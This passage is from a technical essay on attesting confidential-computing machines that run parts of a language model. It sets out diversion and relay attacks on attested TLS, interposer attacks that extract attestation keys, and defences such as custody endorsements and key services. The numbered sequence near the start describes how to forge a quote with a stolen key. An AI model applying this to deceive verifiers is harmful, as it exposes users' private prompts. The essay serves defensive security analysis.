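In a diversion attack, A's connection ends at a different machine that also produces an acceptable quote. Sardar (2026), in *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS*, assumes an attacker who controls the network and has the attestation key of any one machine in the world. None of B's keys has to leak:

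1. M buys a server and extracts its attestation key.
2. A dials B, and M redirects the connection to an ordinary PC.
3. M generates a key pair on the PC and receives A's nonce.
4. M writes a quote with the approved measurement, A's nonce and the hash of M's own public key, and signs it with the extracted attestation key.
5. A finds a certificate chain that leads to the chip maker and a measurement on its list, so it sends the activations.

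A has checked what software the other side claims to run, but not whose machine it is. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) reports this weakness in RA-TLS and in an IETF proposal that added a nonce to it. Both send the quote in place of the usual certificate, so the client never verifies the server's identity. One compromised TEE could therefore endanger every connection that relies on these protocols.

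Even without a stolen key, M can also redirect a connection to an intact TEE that runs the same program on M's premises. The activations then arrive in protected memory, but M can try to attack the machine physically.

If A also checks B's peer ID, M can't divert a connection meant for B without B's identity key. The quote must also be bound to that key or to the connection the key authenticated. Sardar expects attestation after the handshake to prevent diversion because it ties the quote to the underlying connection. This still requires the ordinary handshake to establish B's identity, because otherwise M could write the exported value of its own session into the forged quote.

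In a permissionless network, M can skip the diversion and join as a new node with the extracted attestation key. Its peer ID is then genuine and its quote looks valid. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes a partial remedy, a signed endorsement tying the machine to an organisation that can keep physical attackers out.

### What the formal analyses found

Sardar and various co-authors searched for such attacks with ProVerif, a program that analyses descriptions of protocols. In its model, the attacker can read, block, change and send messages but can't break the cryptography. The researchers specify which keys may leak and which property should hold, and ProVerif looks for a sequence of messages that violates that property.

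The work on diversion appeared at the AsiaCCS conference in 2026. For the paper on relay attacks, accepted at ESORICS 2026, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet started from a version of attested TLS in which they had already fixed diversion. They tested this property:

If A accepts a quote in a session with secret *x*, and B issued that quote in a session with secret *y*, then *x* = *y*.

The secret can be any of three values, which give three levels of binding. At level 1, it is the shared secret *g^(ab)*. At level 2, it is A's handshake key, which also depends on the complete ClientHello and ServerHello. At level 3, it is A's application key, which protects the activations and depends on every handshake message through B's Finished. A scheme that reaches one level also reaches those below it.

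The researchers tested seven ways to fill the quote's free field during the handshake.

| What the field contains | Where it was in use |
|---|---|
| The client's random number from the TLS handshake | Meta's original design |
| A separate nonce for attestation | – |
| The early exporter, a value that TLS derives from the ClientHello | – |
| The server's public key | – |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | – |
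| Attestation nonce and public key | Contrast, Cocos AI, a demonstration by the Confidential Computing Consortium and Meta's updated design |
| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | An earlier IETF draft |

In *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, Sardar (2026) reported to the IETF that none of the seven reached even level 1. The three schemes that include the server's public key fail only if the private key has leaked. The security company Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system, which processes WhatsApp messages in TEEs, without using formal methods and had not found the relay attack.

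The researchers reported the flaw to Cocos AI, a confidential computing platform, in October 2025. In March 2026, it was listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-33697, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. It affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2. A redesign in version 0.7.0 had not helped, and no patch was available when the entry appeared.

Sardar and colleagues point out that Heartbleed, a famous flaw in TLS software, also scored 7.5, but the matching scores make the two flaws look much more alike than they are. Anyone on the internet could exploit Heartbleed without prior access, whereas OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) rates the Cocos flaw as requiring local access and a complex attack.

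By September 2026, Sardar and colleagues had listed 14 published entries for attestation during the handshake. Three describe the original Cocos flaw. The most severe entry describes Contrast's failure to detect some swapped software images, which is a different problem from a relayed quote. The list also includes a simple and serious mistake in Cocos AI, which accepted AMD quotes with an empty or missing field, so those quotes were not tied to any connection.

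Several projects have since stopped using attestation during the handshake. The Confidential Computing Consortium archived its demonstration on 22 July 2026, and the earlier IETF draft was withdrawn the next day. On 4 September, Privasys switched two of its libraries to attestation after the handshake, which Google and Microsoft already used. As of September, Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast and Meta's system vulnerable.

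### The dispute over early attestation

The IETF's SEAT working group is developing a standard for attestation over TLS, and some participants still want to do it during the handshake. Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026) published a revised proposal for this in August, *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security*. They argue that applications would need little more than a configuration change, and that security should not depend on application code, which tends to be less secure than widely shared components. Both sides would also know who they are dealing with as soon as the handshake ends.

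Their quote contains a value that, somewhat simplified, is

H( H(ClientHello, ServerHello), H(B's public key) )

Both sides contribute new random numbers to every handshake, so the value differs between connections. Sheffer and colleagues conclude that nobody can use a quote from one connection in another. They assume the private key never leaves the TEE and recommend using ordinary certificates as well. They say the design still needs formal validation.

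Sardar and colleagues reply that this cannot prevent relay attacks because the value contains no shared secret. M can calculate the value for a session with A, but M also needs B's TEE to sign it. Whether M can get that signature seems to depend on where B's handshake runs. If the handshake runs inside the TEE, B's program calculates the value from its own connection and would not normally sign M's. If it runs on the host, B's operator can complete the handshake outside the TEE and have the TEE sign whatever value is needed. Sheffer and colleagues require the TEE to check that the value includes its own public key, but they concede that this does not secure TLS software outside the TEE. Nodes should therefore approve only programs that run the whole handshake inside the TEE.

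Sardar (2025) compared five ways to repair attestation during the handshake. Only one tied the quote to the shared secret and the handshake key, and none tied it to the application key. That one changes an existing TLS message, which the SEAT group's charter forbids. Sardar had once recommended attestation during the handshake in a talk abstract, calling it secure, and fast because it saves a round trip.

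That saving is small compared with the time attestation takes. Markus Rudy, who works on Contrast, measured a median of 1,020 milliseconds on Intel TDX from opening a connection to receiving the quote, and another 340 to verify it. On AMD SEV-SNP, the first step took 140 milliseconds. With the Intel figures, an extra 100-millisecond round trip adds about 7%. Yaroslav Rosomakho, another participant, objects that a delay after the connection has opened can disrupt streaming more than a slow handshake does, and suggests a separate layer that holds back all data until attestation succeeds. This would suit inference nodes, which must not send activations before then anyway.

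Some vendors consider the flaw real but narrow. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, stresses that it breaks only one way of combining attestation with a connection, not the hardware or attestation itself. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells an alternative that first attests each TEE, then gives a shared secret only to those that pass. The TEEs use this secret to authenticate their connections.

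This works for a company that runs all the machines. In a network of strangers, whoever hands out the secret becomes a central authority. The secret also has to reach the right TEE, which again requires a quote tied to a key or a connection. If every node has the same secret, anyone who extracts it from one TEE can impersonate all the others.

Kolga and Albers (2026), in *Why Your RA-TLS Private Key Is the Weakest Link*, propose protecting the TLS key with a more isolated layer inside the confidential virtual machine. This helps if an attacker breaks into the main operating system, but may not help if the attacker targets the processor.

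The IETF has not settled the dispute, and both sides' documents are still drafts. Sardar knows of no attack on attestation after the handshake, but work on a formal security proof was still under way in April 2026. Attestation after the handshake is still the better choice for inference nodes, because they may keep connections open for a long time and can request a new quote without interrupting them. It should also work with the Noise handshake that libp2p offers, because both ends of a Noise connection can derive a value unique to the session.

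### TLSLatch and attested DNS

TLSLatch, the system by Gu, Chen and colleagues, ties a quote to the current connection without changing the application or its TLS software. A program in B's confidential virtual machine watches for the ServerHello and reads *g^b* from it. It confirms that the message came from a local connection and requests a quote with

H(server label, type of key exchange, *g^b*)

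On A's side, another program lets the ClientHello through, then holds back everything else A sends until the quote matches the *g^b* that A received.

A thief M who has B's long-term TLS key still can't pass this check. If M sends its own *g^m*, M has no matching quote, and if M forwards B's *g^b*, M can't calculate the session keys without stealing the secret *b*, which changes with every connection. The quote doesn't need to contain a shared secret. However, the approved software must attest only to values that B's own TLS software generated inside the TEE, so the protection fails if M controls a TEE that A accepts.

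In tests with a confidential virtual machine on a Hygon processor, TLSLatch added 3 to 6 milliseconds to a small request. A 64 MB transfer took at most 4.6% longer than with ordinary TLS. The server handled only about 270 new connections per second, because each needs its own quote. A batch mode raised the rate to almost 2,900 but confirmed connections about 4.5 seconds later, which is too late for activations.

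Attested DNS instead ties the quote to a name. The ordinary Domain Name System translates names such as usenix.org into network addresses. Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent Attested DNS for Confidential Computing Services*, turn it into a directory of attested machines:

1. B's program generates a key inside the TEE and obtains a quote that covers the key, B's address and its domain name.
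2. The name server checks the quote against the published rules for that name, then publishes the address, key and quote together.
3. A looks up the name, checks the quote and expects the published key when it connects.

The name servers run in TEEs and record all rules and quotes in a public log. This makes diversion harder, because a machine that doesn't satisfy the rules for B's name can't register under it. But the quote is tied to a key rather than to a session, so anyone who steals the private key can still pose as B.

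Attested DNS also keeps a central authority. Each zone's owner sets the rules for its names, and clients must trust a small number of root servers. Nodes could publish quotes in a distributed hash table instead, but A would then have to check the quotes itself.

### Attestation in both directions

B should also check A, because otherwise it may run its layers on activations from an unapproved program. On some links, this check also protects confidentiality, because the machine that opens a TLS connection is the client even if it will be receiving the data. A home PC behind a router often can't accept incoming connections, so it may have to connect to the node that will send it activations. The PC is then the client, but it receives the user's data and has to prove what it is running.

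The published relay analyses don't cover this case. Sardar and colleagues modelled only server authentication, the usual arrangement in confidential computing, and made no claims about other configurations. Their results don't apply directly to client authentication because the client sends its certificate after the server's Finished message. By then the application keys are available, so a client could in principle tie its quote to them even during the handshake.

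Using the same check in both directions can create a new weakness. Suppose both sides put H(nonce, exported value) into their quotes, and M connects to A from an ordinary PC. A challenges M with a nonce, and M sends the same nonce back as a challenge to A. A's hardware signs a quote for it, and M returns that quote to A. A's own quote then passes A's check, because it contains an approved measurement, the right nonce and the exported value of the right session.

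To prevent this, each side can add its role:

H(role, nonce, exported value)

If A dialled, it then expects a quote labelled "listener". Otherwise, it expects one labelled "dialler". TLSLatch uses different labels for the client's and the server's values, while Sheffer and colleagues include each side's own public key. With attested DNS, both sides can look up each other's keys and rely on the rules each name had to satisfy.

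Attesting both machines need not take much longer than attesting one. Between two confidential virtual machines, a small exchange took 2.2 milliseconds with ordinary TLS, 6.1 when TLSLatch attested only the server, and 8.9 when it attested both. The two checks overlapped with the handshake, and the client's challenge needed no extra round trip.

One side still has to send its quote first. Sardar warns that when attestation happens during the handshake, a malicious client could collect details of a server's hardware and firmware without proving anything about itself. In TLSLatch's two-way mode, the client goes first, and the server sends its own quote only after checking the client's. This protects the server from unverified clients, but a dishonest server can still collect the client's details.

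## Proving who has physical control of a machine

All these checks rely on attestation keys that never leave the processor. In an open network, though, the operator the TEE must keep out may have physical possession of the machine and unlimited time to attack it. In autumn 2025, researchers presented three attacks that let such an operator break server TEEs with cheap equipment.

### What the attacks achieved

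WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail each use an interposer, a device that sits between the processor and its memory modules. According to The Hacker News (2025), WireTap mainly breaks the secrecy of protected memory, while Battering RAM mainly breaks its integrity. TEE.fail extends WireTap to newer servers.

| Attack | Equipment | Affected systems | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | About $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Attestation key, forged SGX quotes |
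| Battering RAM | Under $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV with DDR4 memory | Read and write access to SGX's protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | On Intel, the attestation key and forged quotes; on AMD, signing keys of protected programs |

With WireTap, the researchers extracted a server's attestation key within 45 minutes, SecurityWeek reports. They could then sign a quote for any program, and Intel's verification software accepted it. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, they demonstrated the attack on four blockchain networks. One was Secret Network, which keeps its users' data encrypted. A node with a forged quote joined the test network and received the consensus seed, a secret that all trusted nodes share.

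Earlier work estimated that such equipment cost around $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that hobbyists can build it from second-hand parts for under $1,000, even for the DDR5 memory in current servers. The researchers forged a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements, and it still passed verification as "UpToDate", Intel's highest trust level. Checking the firmware version would not help B, because the machine whose key they extracted was fully patched.

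In the result most relevant to inference, the team presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own and ran an interface for a language model without any TEE protection. If the processor's quote is forged, the measured software that ties the GPU to the processor may not be running. C's operator could run the layers on a gaming PC, tie a forged quote to the connection, copy every activation and still pass all of B's checks.

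Chuang and colleagues also extracted a private key from a Secret node's enclave, which gave them the network's master key without forging a quote. A network that gives every node the same secret can therefore expose all its data to one dishonest operator. Splitting a model across nodes doesn't require such a secret, so a compromised node exposes only the requests that pass through it.

On AMD's newest server processors, the team extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine. C's identity key could leak in the same way. AMD's attestation key is harder to reach because, unlike Intel's, it does not pass through main memory. But *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the secret behind the attestation keys of EPYC Milan, an older AMD generation, so a locked server room does not prevent every theft of an attestation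 key.

### Why the encryption gives way

The processor encrypts everything it writes to memory, but the result depends on only three things:

ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

Writing the same data to the same memory address twice produces the same ciphertext. Someone who watches the memory can tell when a value recurs and can match ciphertexts to known values. This works for data with few possible values, such as those in some steps of a cryptographic calculation. It probably reveals little about activations, which are long lists of numbers that rarely repeat. The operator gets activations by stealing the key and running the layers outside the TEE.

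The earlier version of SGX for PCs resisted this kind of attack because its encryption included a value that changed with every write. Intel dropped this feature on servers to raise the limit on protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. Node C's 35 GB of weights would be almost 70 times the old limit. Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change the encryption in existing processors, so they will remain vulnerable.

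Intel (2025) recommends the optional integrity mode on newer Xeons against attacks like Battering RAM, which make the processor use one memory location under several addresses. The mode does not stop an attacker who only reads memory.

### Why the makers consider it out of scope

Intel does not treat the attacks as security flaws and has not listed them in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It cites a 2021 publication in which it had already excluded them, and it maintains that position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no countermeasures either, for the same reason.

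The makers designed these systems for clouds. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that the threat model treats a cloud company's administrators as untrusted, even those with full control of the hypervisor, but assumes that whoever hosts the running machine won't tamper with the hardware. A customer of a large cloud can reasonably accept this, since the company has guards, cameras and a reputation to lose. In a network of strangers, B would have to trust C's operator, which B introduced attestation to avoid. Chuang and colleagues criticise blockchain projects for this mismatch.

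Intel advises anyone who relies on a quote to find out how well the machine that produced it is physically protected, which the quote itself doesn't show. The Ritual engineer notes that a TDX quote from Google's cloud looks exactly like one from a basement where somebody runs Google's published firmware.

### How a custody endorsement works

A custody endorsement is a signed statement of which organisation physically controls a given processor. It relies on a unique identifier that each processor with a TEE reveals during attestation. Suppose C stands in the data centre of a hosting company, H:

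1. H's staff obtain attestation data from C, check the chip maker's signature and read the processor's identifier.
2. H signs an endorsement:

   endorsement = Sign_H(processor identifier, owner's name, validity dates)

3. H publishes the endorsement or gives it to C's operator.
4. B checks C's quote and its tie to the connection, as before.
5. B checks H's signature on the endorsement, the dates, and whether H has revoked it.
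6. B compares the identifier in the endorsement with the one in C's attestation data. If they match, B knows that C's processor is one that H claims to control.

A thief with an extracted Intel key can forge the measurement but not the identifier, because the identifier is in the certificate Intel issued for the key. The forged quotes therefore carry the identifier of the thief's own processor, which H has not endorsed. Copying C's endorsement doesn't help the thief, because it contains a different machine's identifier. On AMD, the identifier is a field in the quote itself, so B should also check that it matches AMD's certificate for the key.

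B has to know H's public key beforehand and believe that H guards its machines, because anyone can create a signing key and use it to sign a valid endorsement of a server on their own desk. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) leaves it to each user of the format to decide which endorsers to trust and how to get their keys.

An endorsement also doesn't show where the processor was before H bought it. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a question on Intel's forum, Elod points out that somebody could steal a second-hand processor's key months or years before it is installed and use it later. Elod asks whether running a recovery procedure and then locking the machine away would be enough, but nobody replied. Intel's endorsement scheme partly solves this problem, because a factory reset gives the machine a new identifier.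 H can reset the machine on arrival and endorse only the new identifier. Quotes that a thief forges with the old key then carry an identifier that H never endorsed.

### Five ways to vouch for a machine

Several schemes put this idea into practice. They differ mainly in who may vouch and on which hardware.

| Scheme | Who vouches | Hardware | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLEK | AMD, for cloud companies registered with it | AMD SEV-SNP | No separate endorsement to check |
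| Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) | The owner or a company acting for it | Intel SGX and TDX | Not published |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | Intel, AMD and Arm | About 5 ms |
| Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) | The company that certifies the machine's security chip | Intel TDX in the prototype | About 300 to 550 ms |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Witnesses, with a vote of the members | Processors with a unique identifier | A registry lookup |

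With AMD's VLEK, a processor signs its quotes with a key that AMD has certified for a particular cloud company, instead of its usual key. The quote then shows which company the machine belongs to. AMD offers VLEKs to cloud companies, and its documentation gives little reason to think that a university or a small host could use one.

Sources disagree on whether Intel's POE is available. The Ritual engineer says the tools have not shipped, while *TEE Anchor*, from September 2026, states that Intel ships POE with DCAP, its attestation software. Intel released the tools in stages. In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, Benny_Intel announced on the company's forum that the first version of its generator could only read identifiers. By 23 July 2026, Bronk and colleagues had listed two open-source tools, one that creates and signs endorsements and another that checks them against a quote. H can therefore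 issue endorsements now but has to distribute them separately. Intel has described a later version that would include them in the quote, and the Ritual engineer expects many hosts to wait for it.

POE has no built-in way to revoke a single endorsement. Intel's generator makes endorsements valid for five years by default. If H sells C after one year without resetting it, B could keep accepting the endorsement for another four years. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter validity periods and a factory reset whenever a machine changes owner.

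TEE Anchor uses ordinary certificates and lets each organisation publish its own revocation list, which is faster than waiting for a chip maker to act. Checking an endorsement took 5.2 milliseconds on Intel TDX, about a third as long as checking the quote. The scheme works with processors from several makers, but its author could test the Arm version only in an emulator because the hardware was not available. It does not yet support identifiers that owners can reset, so second-hand processors are harder to handle than with POE.

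*TEE Anchor* also argues that knowing a machine's owner prevents relay attacks on attested TLS, because an attacker would have to steal a key, which requires physical access. This argument holds only under the paper's assumptions. Attackers can also obtain keys without physical access, so B should still tie the quote to the session.

DCEA checks the host's software as well as its location. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, combine the processor's quote with one from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records hashes of the software the host starts. The cloud company certifies the TPM. In the stricter of two versions, the check works like this:

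1. The TPM records the host's start-up software, including the hypervisor.
2. A virtual TPM for C's virtual machine receives a signing key that works only if the host started approved software.
3. C's program puts the hash of the matching public key into the processor's quote.
4. B checks both quotes, the cloud company's certificate, the hash of the key, and whether the two sets of start-up measurements agree.

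The hash in step 3 prevents a mix-and-match attack, in which an operator runs the virtual machine at home and forwards the TPM requests to a rented cloud server. Comparing measurements alone would not reveal this, because two machines with the same software produce the same measurements.

Rezabek and colleagues proved that DCEA resists an attacker who controls all the host's software, but the proof assumes that nobody can forge the processor's signature. Somebody with an extracted Intel key could presumably rent a cloud server and write the hash of its TPM key into a forged quote. B should therefore also use POE to check that the processor's identifier belongs to the cloud company. Rezabek and colleagues consider DCEA and POE complementary, since an endorsement alone does not show whether a cloud company runs a modified hypervisor.

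The Proof of Cloud Alliance, despite the similar name, mainly relies on people. Witnesses verify that a particular provider controls a particular processor, and a majority of the member organisations must approve the processor's entry in a shared registry. This works even if the hosting company refuses to sign anything. But somebody has to check every processor individually, which becomes impractical in a large network, and someone could move the machine after the visit. The Alliance plans to add DCEA and continuous monitoring, but neither was in operation when the Ritual engineer reviewed the project.

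### Processor identifiers against Sybil attacks

The same identifiers can make it more expensive for one attacker to pose as multiple nodes. If a network allows only one node per processor, the attacker who needed 111 deposits for a 10% share needs 111 processors instead. Stealing an attestation key lets the attacker add only one node, because every quote signed with that key can be traced to the same processor.

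However, 111 processors can belong to one person. Endorsements don't settle this, because they identify whoever controls the building, not the customer who rents the machine. Three honest operators who rent from H would appear to be one owner, and an attacker could appear to be three owners by renting from three companies. The rule can also exclude honest operators, because a cloud company often runs virtual machines for several customers on one server, and only the first of those customers could join.

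A network that bans cheats by identifier needs one they can't change. A factory reset changes the Platform Instance ID that POE uses, so a banned operator could reset the machine and return if somebody endorses it again. Intel processors also have a permanent Processor Registration ID, but Intel's tool reads it from the machine's registration documents, not from quotes.

A fixed identifier also reduces the operator's privacy. Bronk and colleagues warn that outsiders can use it to track a machine from one connection to the next. Rezabek and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which could let C prove that its machine is on an approved list without revealing which entry it is.

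### The retreat to allowlists

The WireTap paper recommended that networks require further permission instead of admitting arbitrary nodes as trusted ones. The networks attacked in the paper, Secret, Phala, Crust and IntegriTEE, did so by adding allowlists (lists of machines or operators that may join) or moving to other arrangements. BuilderNet, an Ethereum block-building system that TEE.fail targeted, already restricted who could run a node. The Ritual engineer found no network that responded to the attacks by staying open to anyone with a valid quote.

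Projects that relied on a quote alone were most at risk. Automata provides programs that check Intel quotes on 11 blockchains, and the researchers showed on a test network that these programs accept a forged quote. The programs checked the signature correctly, but the forged quote had been signed with a real Intel key. Several projects that use Automata also restrict the software or the IP addresses they accept. Only the IP restriction offers any protection against a forger, who can copy an approved software measurement into the quote.

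Some networks have since partly reopened. Secret admits nodes on Microsoft's Azure without individual approval because Azure's signature shows where the machine is. Other nodes must be on Secret's allowlist or be approved by a vote. Secret, NEAR, Oasis and Nillion announced a joint effort on Proof of Cloud.

### Whether endorsed entry is still permissionless

The Ritual engineer calls a network permissionless if anyone who can produce a valid quote with an endorsement can take part, but concedes that such a network may not meet a strict definition of the term. An open network can still be concentrated. If anyone may join but every node runs in Google's American data centres, one company and one government can reach them all.

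A reader of the essay objected that its first half explains why nobody should trust TEEs and its second half recommends trusting a few large clouds, and asked whether the argument came down to "we should just trust GCE/Azure/AWS?" The engineer answered that the attacks discredit today's TEEs only when the attacker has physical control of the machine. The clouds keep machines away from such attackers, and schemes like POE and Proof of Cloud are meant to let many other companies do the same. The engineer accepts that relying on a few companies is a drawback and that endorsements don't protect against governments.

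The answer is sound for physical attacks. Relying on H only for the hardware also requires less trust than relying on H for everything. An interposer attack in a guarded data centre requires somebody to bring in equipment, install it on a running server and collect the data, and several employees would probably notice. Without a TEE, one administrator could copy the activations from a desk. But the advantage shrinks if H also supplies firmware that nobody outside can inspect.

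Another reader argued that gatekeeping can make a network more decentralised, because existing members who admit newcomers under strict rules may keep out a Sybil attacker who would otherwise take over. This depends on the members being independent and admitting people they don't know.

Endorsed entry is not permissionless if that means operators need nobody's approval. The endorsement requirement most affects people who own a suitable server and keep it at home or in an office. They can move it to a data centre that endorses its customers' machines, but then they pay rent and lose much of the benefit of using idle hardware. Little changes for operators who already rent, as long as their host issues endorsements. The network can still avoid a single gatekeeper, because each node's operator can choose which endorsers to accept. As with approved software, A, B, C and D can form a chain only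 if their choices overlap.

### When a government asks

A guarded building offers no protection against a legal order to the company that owns it. The Ritual engineer's example is the national security letter, which lets the US government demand records and forbid the recipient to tell the customer. The government issued more than 11,000 in 2023. These letters cover only records, so forcing a company to change its firmware would probably take a different kind of order, which could also be secret.

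A cloud company that has to cooperate can record the encrypted traffic and interfere with the software around the TEE, but it lacks the keys to the protected memory. The chip maker might be able to supply those keys if it has kept the secrets behind them, as the engineer suspects. A government with power over both companies could then defeat the TEE without anyone touching the machine. An endorsement would remain valid, since H would still control the processor.

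Spreading a chain across countries weakens confidentiality, because one exposed node is enough to reveal most of the prompt. If each of four governments independently has a 5% chance of gaining access to the node in its country, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^4, or 19%. Using several countries helps against false results, because a government that alters one node's output can't easily alter the output of an independent node elsewhere. To protect the prompt as well, the engineer suggests secure multi-party computation, although it is slower.

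Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, described the more modest aim of making it too expensive for a cloud company to hand over customers' data. Glaze thinks such a company has no reason to steal from its customers because a single whistleblower could destroy the business. The Ritual engineer adds that this argument depends on the laws and market the company operates under, and may not hold for a node in another country.

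### Hardware that needs no endorser

Endorsements would be unnecessary only if a processor could withstand tampering by its owner. The Trustless TEE Initiative coordinates research towards such a processor. One four-year project is developing a signing chip that derives its key afresh from tiny, random variations in its silicon instead of storing it. Probing the chip tends to destroy those variations. Another project is working on open chip designs and a way to inspect finished chips without damaging them, so that buyers do not have to trust the manufacturer's account of what is inside.

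A signing chip of this kind would make quotes much harder to forge, but the activations in C's memory would also need better encryption. That requires a complete new TEE, which the initiative also plans, but the TEE still needs a feasibility study before construction can start.

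## From one verified pair to a verified chain of nodes

Suppose Apertus 70B runs on eight nodes with ten layers each, beginning with A, B and C. A client that checks only A learns nothing about the other seven, although each of them receives activations from which its operator could recover most of the prompt. All eight therefore have to pass verification before the client sends A any data. The client can check them all itself, each node can check the next one, or a separate service can check them and give keys to those that pass.

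### Three ways to check eight nodes

If the client checks all eight nodes, it asks each one for a quote tied to the connection, notes the node's key, and sends every node the list of keys in order. A's approved program then connects only to a machine that holds the second key on the list, so A doesn't need to check B's quote. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a similar arrangement for requests from Apple's devices to its data centres. There, each request goes to a complete model. The device encrypts the request's key only for nodes whose measurements match a release in a public log. A load balancer suggests which nodes to use but cannot decrypt anything.

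Two parties can also check the same machine independently. In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026), one party has a prompt and the other private adjustments to a model. Each checks the confidential virtual machine before sending its secret, so neither needs a go-between.

If each node checks the next, there are also eight checks in total, one by the client on A and seven by the nodes on the links between them. The client relies on A's measurement to know that A's program checks B properly, and so on down the chain. Neighbours that stay connected can run their checks before a request arrives, and the client has to check only one quote. But if C's operator has forged C's quote, C's approval of the next node is worthless, and the client has no evidence about any node after C.

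An attested key service makes eight checks, and the client makes a ninth to verify the service. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes such a service for a company that licenses an encrypted model to a customer. In a chain of nodes, it could work like this:

1. The service runs in a TEE and has a list of approved measurements.
2. B's program generates a key pair and sends the service a quote that covers the public key.
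3. The service checks the quote, encrypts a shared key with B's public key and sends it to B.
4. B uses the shared key on its connections, which shows its neighbours that it passed.

The service can instead issue each node a certificate for the node's own key. *C8s* and Contrast both do this. According to Edgeless Systems, which develops Contrast, a program called the Coordinator checks every workload and acts as the certificate authority. The user's command-line tool contains the Coordinator's expected measurement, so whoever builds that tool decides which Coordinator the user accepts.

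| Design | Checks | Whom the client relies on, besides the chip makers | What one compromised node exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client checks every node | 8 | Nobody else | Requests that pass through it |
| Each node checks the next | 8 | Every node, to check the one after it | The same requests, and the rest of the chain may be fake |
| Service releases one shared key | 9 | The service | All traffic encrypted with that key |
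| Service issues separate certificates | 9 | The service | Requests that pass through the node |

The client already exchanges data with the network at every token, so it can check eight nodes itself with modest extra work. It can run the checks in parallel.

If every node had to check every other, there would be 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs. With attestation in both directions, the nodes would produce 56 quotes. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GroupTEE*, reduce this to one quote per node and session. The nodes first agree on a group key, then each puts the following value into its quote:

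H(own name, list of members, session number, group key)

Each node must still check seven quotes, but a match confirms that all eight nodes have the same list and the same key. The scheme depends on a certificate authority that registers the members and signs the list for every session. In *Beyond the pod* (2026), the programs exchange newly created certificates and then put the layout of the whole deployment into their quotes before any traffic flows. A chain rarely needs all 28 pairwise checks, because nodes such as C exchange data only with their neighbours, but doing them in advance may be worthwhile in a network that often rearranges its chains.

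### Protecting the service's keys

Sharing one key among all nodes is risky because the key lasts longer than any request. *The Forking Way* (2024) found that three blockchains, Ten, Phala and Secret Network, all derived their encryption keys from a secret that every enclave held. *How Stuff Gets eXposed* describes processor flaws that could have revealed Secret Network's shared secret and, with it, every private transaction since that version of the chain began. Similarly, someone who records encrypted activations today could read them after stealing a shared key next year. It is safer for the service to derive a new key for each request and give it only to the eight nodes involved.

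The key service also needs protection. *Dstack* (Zhou, Wang and Yin, 2025) describes two versions of a key service that runs on several machines. In the simple version, every machine has a copy of the root key, from which the service derives all others. The service keeps running as long as one machine survives, but an attacker who compromises any machine can get the root key. The other version uses Shamir's secret sharing, which divides the key so that any *t* of *n* machines can restore it.

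With *t* = 2, the dealer hides the secret in a line. Suppose the secret is 7. The dealer picks a random slope, say 5, and calculates points on the line 7 + 5*x*. The first machine gets 12, the second 17 and the third 22. Any two machines can combine their points to find the line and its value at *x* = 0, which is the secret. One point reveals nothing about the secret, because a line through it can have any value at *x* = 0. Real systems calculate modulo a large prime and use curves of higher degree for larger *t*. If recovering a key takes three of five machines, a thief who breaks into two learns nothing about the key, and the other three can still recover it if two fail.

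*Towards Decentralized Trust and Governance for SSI-Compliant EUDI Wallets* (2026) uses the same method for digital identity wallets. It also points out that an outage of the chip maker's certificate service can stop verification altogether. Splitting the root key doesn't protect against a forged quote, because the key service still gives the forger a working key. Zhou and colleagues let each application's rules list both the approved software and the machines that may receive keys, which brings back an allowlist.

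### Programs that contain each other's measurements

If B's program is to check C without asking anyone, it needs C's measurement. The obvious solution is to write that measurement into B's program, but this fails when C also has to check B:

measurement of B = H(B's code, measurement of C)

measurement of C = H(C's code, measurement of B)

Neither can be calculated first. Adding C's measurement to B changes B's, which changes C's, and the measurement in B is then wrong.

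Chen and Zhang (2020), in *MAGE*, found a way out for Intel's SGX enclaves. A hash function such as SHA-256 reads its input block by block and keeps a short intermediate value as it goes. Anyone who knows the intermediate value and the remaining blocks can finish the calculation without having the first part. MAGE uses this as follows:

1. The developers of B and C each reserve a segment of the same size at the end of their programs.
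2. They hash everything before that segment, which gives the intermediate values *b* and *c*.
3. They exchange these values and write the same list, (*b*, *c*), into both reserved segments.
4. When B needs C's measurement, it starts from *c* and continues the hash over the list in its own memory. The result is C's complete measurement.

*b* and *c* depend only on the code before the list, so there is no circular dependency. They don't have to be secret, since anyone with the programs can calculate them. In a group of 85 enclaves, each one needs 62 KB of extra memory, and deriving one measurement takes about 21.7 microseconds. Chen and Zhang expect the method to work with AMD's technology too, and between different kinds of TEE, provided they calculate measurements in a similar way.

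A simpler alternative is to accept any program that a certain developer has signed. Chen and Zhang reject this because an old version with a known flaw is signed by the same developer as the repaired one. MAGE avoids that problem, but adding or updating a single program changes the shared list, so the developers have to rebuild all the others. MAGE therefore suits a fixed group better than an open network.

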